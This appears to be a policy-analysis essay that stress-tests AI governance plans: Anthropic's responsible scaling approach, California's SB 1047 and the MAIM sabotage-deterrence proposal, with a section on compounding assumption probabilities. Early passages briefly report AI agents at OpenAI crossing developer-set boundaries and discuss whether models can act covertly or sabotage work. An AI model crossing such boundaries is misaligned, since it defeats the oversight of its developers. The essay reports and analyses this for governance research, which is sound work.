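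Two of his reasons are new since 2024 and bear directly on the plan. Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, so a careful company might be able to build a lead and use the extra time for safety. The plan's supporters had liked this alternative less. It also fits version 3.0 better than the original plan does, because a clear lead is one of the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. But the lead would have to be large, and the company would have to agree that it had one.

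The other new reason is that rough, experimental methods of alignment have worked on more capable models than some people expected. Chan wrote that models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a company's work. He published this before the Hugging Face break-in. In the incidents at OpenAI, agents crossed boundaries that their developers had set. The incidents don't show a model pursuing a lasting goal of its own, but they make his evidence look weaker than it did in the spring. Anthropic's researchers had been less hopeful even earlier, writing in a 2025 post on the company's Alignment Science Blog that the field was unlikely to learn in time how to tell whether a model that seems aligned really is.

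### Which failures people saw coming

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. One protection against this hindsight bias is to count only warnings published before the event and to look for equally confident ones that proved wrong.

The people who proposed RSPs foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea suggests letting a company continue in that case if it tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. A forum post from the same year warned that voluntary standards would be easy to evade, and imagined a version in which a company that abandoned them would at worst have to say so. In assumption-based planning terms, METR's exception was a hedging action, and it weakened the commitment it was meant to accompany.

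Critics also predicted that ambiguous tests would cause trouble. In a discussion of the early RSP, one commenter imagined Anthropic's researchers giving a 10% chance that the next larger model would need ASL-3 protections. The commenter could not say whether the company would or should go ahead. A reader of Bowman's *Checklist* argued in 2024 that the evidence of danger would almost certainly be unclear, that a long pause could kill the company, and that Anthropic would therefore stop only for unequivocal evidence. Karnofsky described a similar problem in 2026. Another reader warned that companies would need protection against the most capable states as soon as AI greatly accelerated research, which was earlier than Bowman's stages allowed for, and that installing it in a hurry would be very expensive.

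Everybody knew the date of the 2024 election and knew that either party could win. The assumption that the next administration would be willing to regulate AI was therefore vulnerable throughout the year. A planner could have written one version of the plan for each outcome without predicting the result.

The speed of progress was less foreseeable. Chan recalls that people in 2024 generally sensed AI was advancing quickly but had no good measure of how quickly. Bowman had already assumed human-level AI within the decade, so he and others could have foreseen that very strong security might take longer to build than the AI it was meant to protect. There is even less evidence that people foresaw the concentration of talent. One of Bowman's readers asked why Anthropic needed to push the frontier at all, which is a related but different worry.

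Many pessimists were wrong about other things. In 2024 people widely believed that Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI and doubted that it could keep up with less computing power. The early-2025 post that pointed out the planners' dependence on a Democratic administration also pointed out, a year before Chan's retrospective, that shorter timelines and the new government had made many governance strategies obsolete. But it mistakenly cited OpenAI's spending on data centres as a sign that Anthropic might not be a true competitor.

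The published warnings show that the plan's supporters had enough information to identify at least three vulnerable assumptions, about rivals, tests and the election, but not that sensible people should have rejected the plan in 2024. METR wrote down what a company should do if the assumption about rivals failed, but the plan had no agreed response if either of the others did.

### A plan that nobody wrote down or owned

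Because the plan had no agreed text, people who had worked on the same idea remembered it differently. The METR post that Chan helped write said that development should be expected to halt wherever tests found dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted RSPs to push companies into building safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Both accounts may be honest, but someone choosing a career or deciding where to donate in 2024 would have drawn different conclusions from each. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

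A plan without an owner also has nobody to watch its signposts. Anthropic's policy has a responsible officer, a public list of changes and numbered versions, the latest being 3.4 as of July 2026 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*). Anyone could have seen the exception widen in October 2024. But nobody was responsible for working out what this meant for a plan that depended on the exception staying narrow, or for telling everyone else that the first step was in trouble. Anthropic could change its part of the plan for its own reasons, and had no duty to consult the researchers, funders and campaigners who were relying on it.

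The 2023 forum post on voluntary standards argues that the field doesn't need a plan. It argues instead for a "playbook" of separate measures, including alignment research, standards, careful companies and better security, each of which helps a little even if the others fail. This has advantages in a field with no central authority, because people can drop what isn't working without waiting for permission. It works less well if the measures depend on the same assumption. By 2026 much of the alignment research, the most ambitious company standard and the leading example of a careful company all depended on Anthropic, so one bad decision there could have damaged all three.

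Writing the plan down would have helped even if nobody owned it. Bowman's *Checklist* committed nobody to anything, but within days of publication readers could point to missing steps, such as how researchers would solve alignment well enough to hand the remaining decisions to governments. A funder or research centre could open the field's next plan to the same scrutiny by publishing a page of its assumptions, with a review date and a named person to watch each one. That person could do the job without any authority over the companies, by publishing a notice when a signpost appeared so that everyone relying on the assumption heard about it at the same time.

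## California's SB 1047 tested as if its enforcers were hostile

A bill is easier to attack than the 2024 plan was, because it has an exact text and names the officials who will enforce it. In August 2024 Neil Chilson published an attack on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that was close to its final votes. *About Neil* (2025), a biography held by Congress, describes Chilson as a lawyer and computer scientist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before becoming head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. He had opposed the bill from the start. He worked out what it would let officials do if they cared more about their careers, or about stopping AI, than about the bill's stated aims.

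### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. They wanted the law to require safety work that the leading companies had already promised to do. Wiener argued in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that voluntary promises can't be enforced and rarely work out well for the public.

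The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol showing how the developer would take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The developer had to test the model before release and could not release it if it still posed such a risk. Each year, the developer had to hire an independent auditor and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

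SB 1047 defined four kinds of critical harm. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity".

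For a first violation, the Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, up to 30%. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop.

### Replacing the well-meaning official

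Public choice theory, a field of political economy, treats officials as people with interests of their own. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) calls applying the theory to a bill "the policy version of red teaming". He argues that legislators want credit for passing a law and have little to do with it afterwards. Enforcers want successful cases, preferably against big names, and they can succeed without persuading a judge. A case may outlast the official who brought it, and a company that expects to win may still settle to avoid the expense of a trial. Most FTC consumer protection cases settle, usually with a "consent order" that restricts the company's behaviour for 20 years.

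SB 1047 reminded him of an FTC consent order because it combined a broad legal standard with audits, record-keeping and incident reports. But the FTC imposes an order on one company after accusing it of breaking the law, while California would have imposed similar duties on every developer above the threshold without accusing them of anything. The comparison is a little unfair, since food and aviation companies also have safety duties before anyone gets hurt, but it explains why an FTC lawyer would worry about the bill.

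### A faulty update and an ambitious prosecutor

In the first scenario, set in 2030, a security company called MobHit sends out a faulty software update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. A subcontractor's tool had checked the code using Clod, a covered model made by Anthropomorphic, and missed the fault. The damage comes to $400 million, and one woman suffers severe kidney damage because her home dialysis machine fails. The reader plays a prosecutor who wants publicity and a win.

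The prosecutor first chooses a defendant. Anthropomorphic is the obvious target because MobHit did not develop the model and the subcontractor is small. The prosecutor then reads everything the company has filed and asks for more. Both steps are possible under the bill's final text, and the Attorney General could demand the full protocol and audit report, including anything the company had redacted for the public. By contrast, Chilson points out, a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit must present an adequate case before getting access to a company's documents.

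Next, the prosecutor has to show critical harm. Chilson's prosecutor relies on the "comparable severity" clause, arguing that $400 million is comparable to $500 million. But the bill raised its dollar amounts with inflation every year from 2026, so at 3% a year the threshold would be about $580 million by 2030. A more serious problem with this argument is that no category treats $500 million of damage as enough by itself. The damage has to come from a cyberattack or from something close to a crime by an unsupervised model, and those conditions would be pointless if the "comparable severity" clause covered any expensive accident. Chilson suggests that the update might even count as a cyberattack, but Clod neither carried out an attack nor explained how to do one.

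The prosecutor would still have some support in the bill's text, which doesn't define "severity" and instructs courts to construe the whole act liberally to achieve its purposes. In a discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, one participant thought an attorney general could try a similar argument but would probably lose. Another expected California's supreme court to choose whatever reading was politically convenient. The clause was poorly drafted, since the legislature could have removed the uncertainty with one sentence, but this scenario would require a very compliant court.

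The prosecutor must also show that Clod contributed to the damage. The bill excluded harm caused by a model combined with other software unless the model had "materially" contributed. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation that favours the bill, adds that judges often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. MobHit wrote the faulty code, and its own checks missed the fault too. Anthropomorphic would have a good defence, but might have to make it in court.

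Finally, Chilson expects the prosecutor to treat the accident as the best evidence that the company had been careless. The final text instead directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so the scale of the damage could still sway a jury. Chilson concedes that this version was fairer than earlier drafts.

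He missed an easier way to reach a penalty. The penalty clause required only a violation that caused bodily harm or property damage, not critical harm, so the dialysis patient and the dead computers would have been enough. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also missed this, writing that the Attorney General could fine a developer only for a violation that caused or enabled critical harm. The prosecutor would still have had to show that the developer broke a duty and that this led to the crash. That would have been hard, because most of the duties concerned weapons, theft and other extreme dangers, and had little to do with spotting bugs in an update.

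Even a weak case might produce a settlement. Chilson's example is Facebook, which paid the FTC $5 billion after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 50 million profiles. He says there is no evidence that any user was injured, but Facebook was already under a consent order, so the FTC could accuse it of many procedural failures. This pressure to settle doesn't depend on how a court would read "comparable severity", which makes it the strongest part of the scenario. It would have been weaker against companies that can spend $100 million training one model, because they can afford a trial. Chilson concludes that developers would be "pursued as liable no matter the underlying facts", but his steps support an investigation in almost any such case and a settlement in some.

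### An official who wants AI development to stop

In the second scenario, which requires no accident, the officials who run the relevant parts of California's existing Government Operations Agency want to stop or slow new models. Under SB 1047, the agency was to update the compute threshold, write rules for auditors and issue safety guidance, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Chilson lists what these officials, or a like-minded Attorney General, might try.

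Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had already answered some of these worries in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, where he explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The table compares each move with the final text.

| Move by a hostile official | What the final text allowed | Does the step hold? |
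|---|---|---|
| Insist on approving a safety protocol before training starts | The developer had to send the Attorney General a copy; nobody had to approve it | Only as informal pressure |
| Open an investigation and seek an injunction against development | The Attorney General could ask for one before any harm, but a court had to agree | Yes for the investigation, rarely for the injunction |
| Issue guidance that "reasonable care" rules out releasing open-source models | Developers had to consider the guidance, which had to be consistent with federal guidance | Partly |
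| Recruit whistleblowers inside AI companies | The bill protected them and let the Attorney General publish their complaints | Yes |
| Change the threshold to reach smaller developers | The agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million | No |
| Put deleted provisions back through the auditing rules | The rules bound auditors, who checked duties already in the bill | Partly |

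Supporters slightly underestimated the risk from guidance. The *Section-By-Section Summary* calls it voluntary, but the bill said that the guidance could include "requirements under" the developer's duties. If a company ignored the guidance, a court might well hold that against it. Earlier drafts would have given a hostile official much more power. They required developers to certify a model's safety to a new regulator before training, and Chilson argues that the regulator could have refused to accept the certificate.

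The Board also offered less protection than its membership suggests. One seat belonged to the open-source community and another to the AI industry, but the governor appointed five of the nine members, subject to state senate confirmation, and could dismiss them at will. A governor hostile to AI would therefore have been the most dangerous opponent under SB 1047, and Chilson's scenario doesn't include one.

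### Costs and delays

Chilson also claims that the bill would "certainly" cost tens of millions of dollars in compliance and auditing, and would probably delay new frontier models by three to six months. He gives no calculation for either figure, and neither follows from his scenarios. He blames the delay on paperwork, but developers had up to 30 days after releasing a new model to submit its statement of compliance, and they could have written the protocol while preparing for training. Testing might have caused delay, although the leading companies had already promised to test their models.

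Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly in a letter that July that it had applied its own, broadly similar policy to two major launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the bill would have imposed comparable work on its rivals. But it was reporting experience, while Chilson was guessing. He is also sure about the bill's costs, though he calls its effect on safety "unknowable".

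### What critics changed in the bill

SB 1047 had lost much of its force before Chilson published. His list of deletions and Calvin's overlap, and together they show that the drafters removed or replaced:

- the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator, along with its power to set requirements before release and the fees that developers would have paid;
- a rule that extended the bill to cheaper models with performance similar to that of the largest ones;
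- the penalty of perjury for false certificates;
- civil penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor imminent risk;
- the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, which became a duty of reasonable care;
- rules requiring uniform prices for AI models and computing power;
- the naming of shutdown and deletion of a model as remedies that a court could order.

Wiener had also dropped an exemption for models that developers could show to be harmless. He accepted this change from the committee examining the bill, according to CalMatters' transcript of an Assembly hearing. The newsletter article *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* points out that the original shutdown rule was incompatible with open models, because their developers don't control other people's copies. The final rule covered only copies that the developer controlled.

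Critics caused many of these changes. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, writes that the Frontier Model Division was removed because of feedback from people worried about excessive overhead, and the pricing rules because of feedback from companies. Anthropic had asked for both deletions three weeks earlier. It had also asked for the bill to drop its mentions of perjury and most enforcement before harm occurred, and offered its support if all its requests were met. Mowshowitz credits the company with many of the August amendments. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it.

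The influential critics were therefore those with something to offer, and they got their changes before Chilson ran his exercise. He had objected to the rule on similar performance in the spring, so he may deserve some credit for its removal. But Anthropic had also asked the drafters to remove "a vague catch-all critical harm provision", which appears to be the clause that Chilson's prosecutor uses, and they left it in. The legislature passed the bill with this fault on 28 and 29 August, more than a month after Anthropic had reported it in writing.

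### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because, in his view, it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warns that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. None of these objections concerned hostile officials. Wiener replied that the governor was criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while the text could still be changed.

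Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. Like the later Illinois law, it requires large developers to have a safety framework and to report to the state on the risks from their internal use of models, according to the California Legislature. Wiener's office described it as turning voluntary commitments into law. The state senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The senate vote on SB 1047 had been 29 to 9.

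SB 53 avoids most of the weaknesses that Chilson named. It defines its threshold for harm with fixed figures for casualties and damage, which Illinois repeated in SB 315 the following year. It has no "comparable severity" clause that a prosecutor could interpret broadly. It also imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so the state mostly has to show that a company broke its own published rules or failed to report something. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the maximum for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million for any newly trained covered model. An ambitious prosecutor could still search a company's documents after an accident, but would have fewer grounds for a case and much smaller penalties to threaten.

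There is no sign that the drafters got these ideas from Chilson. SB 53 looks more like the first half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, which was that developers should publish their safety plans and the state should penalise dishonesty about them without dictating their contents. A co-sponsor said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

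In 2026, legislators in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee proposed similar duties. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports complaints that rigid safety plans would burden developers and that states would end up with conflicting rules. Both complaints concern the burden of compliance, which Chilson had asserted without testing.

### A developer who complies only on paper

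Chilson mentions four other possible abuses but doesn't work through any of them. One is an auditor who follows the letter of the law while keeping the client happy. The obvious companion exercise would give the hostile role to a developer whose chief executive has ordered that SB 1047 must not delay a release.

The developer's lawyers write a long protocol full of tests that the model will easily pass. Mowshowitz jokes that Meta could submit a protocol that only promised to laugh at safety. He notes that this would meet the bill's definition of a protocol but fail its separate list of requirements, so a competent evader would write something less blatant. The developer then hires a lenient auditor and redacts the embarrassing passages as trade secrets. If its rivals do the same, a court comparing their protocols will find this one normal.

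The bill had some defences against weak testing. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, a senior officer had to sign the yearly statement, and employees could report their doubts to the Attorney General. But an official in the Attorney General's office would have to read the protocol and know enough to see that the tests were too easy. Until the model caused harm or posed an imminent risk, the office could seek an injunction over a weak protocol, but not a penalty. Under public choice theory, the official would also have reasons to do nothing, such as a large caseload, a powerful local employer on the other side, and perhaps the hope of working for that employer one day.

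Changes that make Chilson's attack harder make this one easier. When the drafters limited penalties to violations that had caused harm or imminent risk, they stopped both hostile and honest officials from penalizing other violations. SB 53 goes further by letting developers write the rules that the state holds them to. A red team that looked only for abuse by officials would count both changes as improvements.

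### What a partisan red team is worth

Chilson had advantages that a hired critic might lack. He wanted the bill to fail, so he had a strong reason to keep looking for flaws, and he had analysed dozens of FTC cases brought under similarly broad language. He also believed his own objections, and sincerity mattered in the experiments that compared real dissenters with assigned ones. He cited specific sections of the bill, which other people could check, and he admitted that the latest version was much less dangerous than the first. His best findings, about the catch-all clause and the pressure to settle, are useful even to someone who wanted the bill to pass.

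Chilson's hostility also led him to look only for ways the state might do too much, and not for ways it might do too little. He gave the bill's supporters easy reasons to ignore him by calling their motives "deeply misguided" and speculating that most of them are white, well-off and have never met an overzealous law enforcer. He says supporters had mocked earlier warnings of this kind. Insulting them is unlikely to make them take his warning more seriously.

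Such a critic is most useful when paired with a second one who has the opposite fear. A legislative committee could ask someone like Chilson to play the prosecutor and a safety campaigner to play the evasive developer, and have its own lawyers judge whether the text allows each step. Both critics would need to see the bill before legislators agreed the main compromises. Chilson had been criticising SB 1047 since its introduction, but he ran his scenarios only when the text appeared final.

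Chilson ended the article by announcing a legislative red-teaming programme for AI policy and inviting people to join. A reader suggested that a non-partisan foundation could specialise in the work. Neither idea seems to have led to a published exercise. By April 2026 Chilson was defending the Trump administration's four-page framework for national AI policy against critics who called it empty. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) compares the framework to the term sheet that opens a business negotiation. If Congress turns it into a bill, he could revive the programme by testing that bill, whose aims he shares.

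## Deterring a race to superintelligence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival governments threaten sabotage to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No court can stop the United States or China from racing, whereas a court could have ordered a developer to obey SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

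Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has two reasons to fear a rival close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may develop new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps by disabling their nuclear forces. A threatened government would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, by means ranging from covert interference to strikes on data centres. Since each government would expect this from the others, none would try for dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

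### A description and a goal

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) both as a description and as a goal. One heading calls it the default regime, and the section under the next heading advises governments to maintain it by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs the description and the goal, and a reply posted under their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. According to the reply, the description is that rivals can currently watch and cripple any large AI project, and the goal is to keep this true as the technology changes.

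If MAIM already restrained the great powers, governments would presumably be threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, asks why nobody observes such threats yet, apart from export controls. That counts against the claim that MAIM is already in force, but it doesn't settle whether governments should start making the threats.

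Researchers at three organisations attacked the proposal within months: RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where Wildeford and Delaney worked. They wrote as individuals rather than for their employers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered them that September. The dispute concerns at least five load-bearing assumptions:

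1. Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
2. Governments agree on what counts as dangerous.
3. Sabotage can do enough damage.
4. The saboteur expects no ruinous retaliation.
5. The delay is long enough to matter.

### Seeing the danger and agreeing on it

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets unconnected with dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail. Spying might not provide enough information either. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, for instance, and a model's abilities can keep growing after its training ends. Even Anthropic struggled to judge whether its own model could automate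 AI research, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the proposal understates how hard it would be for governments to observe each other's progress. Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief, so he published a serious objection to his own plan.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax. They also reject the suggestion that AI could reach superintelligence too quickly for anyone to react, since most projections allow months or years. Finally, they argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The last point is true, but it doesn't support the assumption. A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and a government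 that only suspects a project exists may strike too early.

The second assumption concerns the red line, the point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. The proposal's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which a government could react. All the critics also worry about "salami slicing", in which a country automates its research a little at a time and no single step seems worth a war.

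Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later article that weighs both sides, Delaney adds that Russia is deterred to some extent even though it doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

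These examples differ from MAIM because a court decides what "reasonable" means, as one would have done under SB 1047, while nobody has that authority over Washington and Beijing. Both sides would also notice a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border, but they might miss the month when AI systems took over the last research tasks from people. The stronger points in the reply are that governments could keep talking about which developments alarm them, and that a small act of sabotage would show a rival it had gone too far.

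Both assumptions depend on a third, that leaders believe a rival's lead would be ruinous. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would necessarily be so. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and suggest that it could steal the models it couldn't build and protect its nuclear forces from an AI-assisted first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are as aware of this as American ones.

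That last assumption looks like the mirroring that the British red-teaming handbook warns against. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, China might not be frightened enough to threaten sabotage.

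### Doing enough damage without starting a war

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the first RAND critique, appeared in the same month as the proposal. Mazarr later summarised it as arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project rather than stop it. Its example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached in Iran's nuclear programme. In the crisis games that the essay draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. The essay acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

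Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are much more fragile than this. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large to hide easily, and chips from supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting these would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on AI. Their case is reasonable for today's industry, but it could weaken. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

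The reply also reveals an awkward drawback of MAIM, which works best if AI companies remain easy to attack. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security, which hurt the 2024 plan, would therefore be useful under MAIM. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep powerful models out of terrorists' hands. Companies would need defences that could stop terrorists but not a rival government, and they would have to rely on governments not to pass on what they stole.

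Even if sabotage would work, fear of the response might prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same American threat to show that vague red lines deter, but if it does deter, it also deters China from sabotage.

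Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike MAD, depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out an attack. This answers the objection that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that deters nuclear attack, but a Chinese leader still wouldn't know how the United States would react to losing a data centre. Their escalation ladder addresses that problem better. It is a sequence of increasingly severe measures that would start small and leave time to negotiate. They also expect attitudes to change. They write that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and that governments that understand superintelligence may come to regard sabotage as self-defence.

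The historical precedents for sabotage are poor guides to this case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats a regime of mutual sabotage as a possible default, lists attacks on the weapons programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States. China and the United States would each be attacking a nuclear power of roughly its own strength. The RAND researchers fear that the two countries would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war, a condition they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

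### Gaining enough time

Rehman and colleagues object to the fifth assumption because a country loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. MIRI similarly argues that a delay alone can't outweigh the prize of permanent dominance, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider attacks, which carry a greater risk of war.

The RAND comparison is too simple, because a country that stopped short of a recursion would keep its data centres and could still use them for ordinary AI, whereas a sabotaged country might lose them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat might push a determined rival towards less risky methods than a recursion, and it would make that rival spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival ignored repeated warnings, other governments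 would at least learn what it intended. The aim is to delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until governments have a system of deterrence they can verify.

Delaney sets the threshold for a long enough delay at six months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as in the Illinois example, it would almost triple in that time, so a six-month delay is substantial. But the delay would achieve little unless researchers used it to make AI safer or governments used it to reach an agreement.

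### Multiplying the assumptions

Suppose each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A planner who checked them one at a time might approve every one and still have a plan that fails two times in three. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the 80% estimate, since the plan would work 59% of the time at 90% each and only 17% at 70%.

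Delaney does this calculation for MAIM with three premises. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. The product, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, is about 25%. The three figures are Delaney's own judgement, which he explains at length, but a product like this can mislead even with better figures.

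The 33% is correct only because each 80% was an estimate "given that the earlier ones hold". If a planner instead judges each assumption separately and then multiplies, the answer is right only if the assumptions are independent. If all five depended on whether AI development stays concentrated in a few huge data centres, they would hold or fail together, and the plan would have an 80% chance of working. If no two assumptions could fail together, their five 20% chances of failure would add up to 100%, and the plan would never work. MAIM's assumptions are correlated in both directions. Concentrated data centres are easier both to watch and to damage, but the more damage an attack does, the more violently the victim is likely to respond.

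Delaney's premises depend on one another, although he calls them "largely independent". They don't need to be independent, because he makes the later estimates conditional on the earlier ones. He notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. If China does act, it has therefore probably judged that the United States will back down, and it may be right. The last estimate should take this into account, which is easy to forget when filling in one number at a time.

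Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out partial success and other ways of avoiding a race. Delaney counts his second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI. If the United States expected sabotage and never began to race, that premise would be false even though MAIM had succeeded completely. He mentions this possibility, but the 25% doesn't include it. The world might also avoid a race because AI progress slowed or because the two governments signed a treaty for reasons of their own. If a plan has a 33% chance of working and things turn out well 30% of the time when it fails, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53%.

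Finally, the answer depends on how finely somebody divides the argument. This lets a critic make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting its assumptions, or a supporter make it look safe by merging them. For example, "rivals can see a dangerous project in time" could become "spies will detect it" and "leaders will believe the spies in time". Anyone who gives each half 80% now has six assumptions and a total of 26%, although nothing in the world has changed. To be consistent, the halves must multiply to the original 80%, or about 89% each, but people tend to write down whatever number they usually use for "likely". MIRI's checklist for successful deterrence has seven conditions, while Delaney's argument has three premises. At 80% for each item, the checklist would give MAIM a 21% chance and the argument would give it 51%.

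A planner can guard against this by writing down exactly what would count as success and estimating its probability directly, before multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions. If the direct estimate is 50% and the product is 25%, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out why is likely to be more informative than either number. The product also doesn't show which assumption to work on. With five assumptions at 80%, making any one of them certain raises the product to 41%, so the choice depends on which is easiest to protect and which would do the most harm if it failed.

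### What the critiques changed

In their 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja play down the comparison with nuclear deterrence that gave MAIM its name, calling it a teaching aid and saying that their case rests on the particular features of AI. They also set a lower standard of success. They accept that if a recursion proved too fast to serve as a red line, governments could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines, which partly answers MIRI's objection. When they published the reply, Khoja wrote that it was perhaps a better argument for AI deterrence than the original paper.

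The lower standard makes MAIM easier to defend but harder to test. Supporters can count the threat as a success if a rival slows down, but also if the rival protects its data centres and carries on, since the threat has then cost the rival money and revealed its intentions. They would need to say what outcome would persuade them that MAIM had failed.

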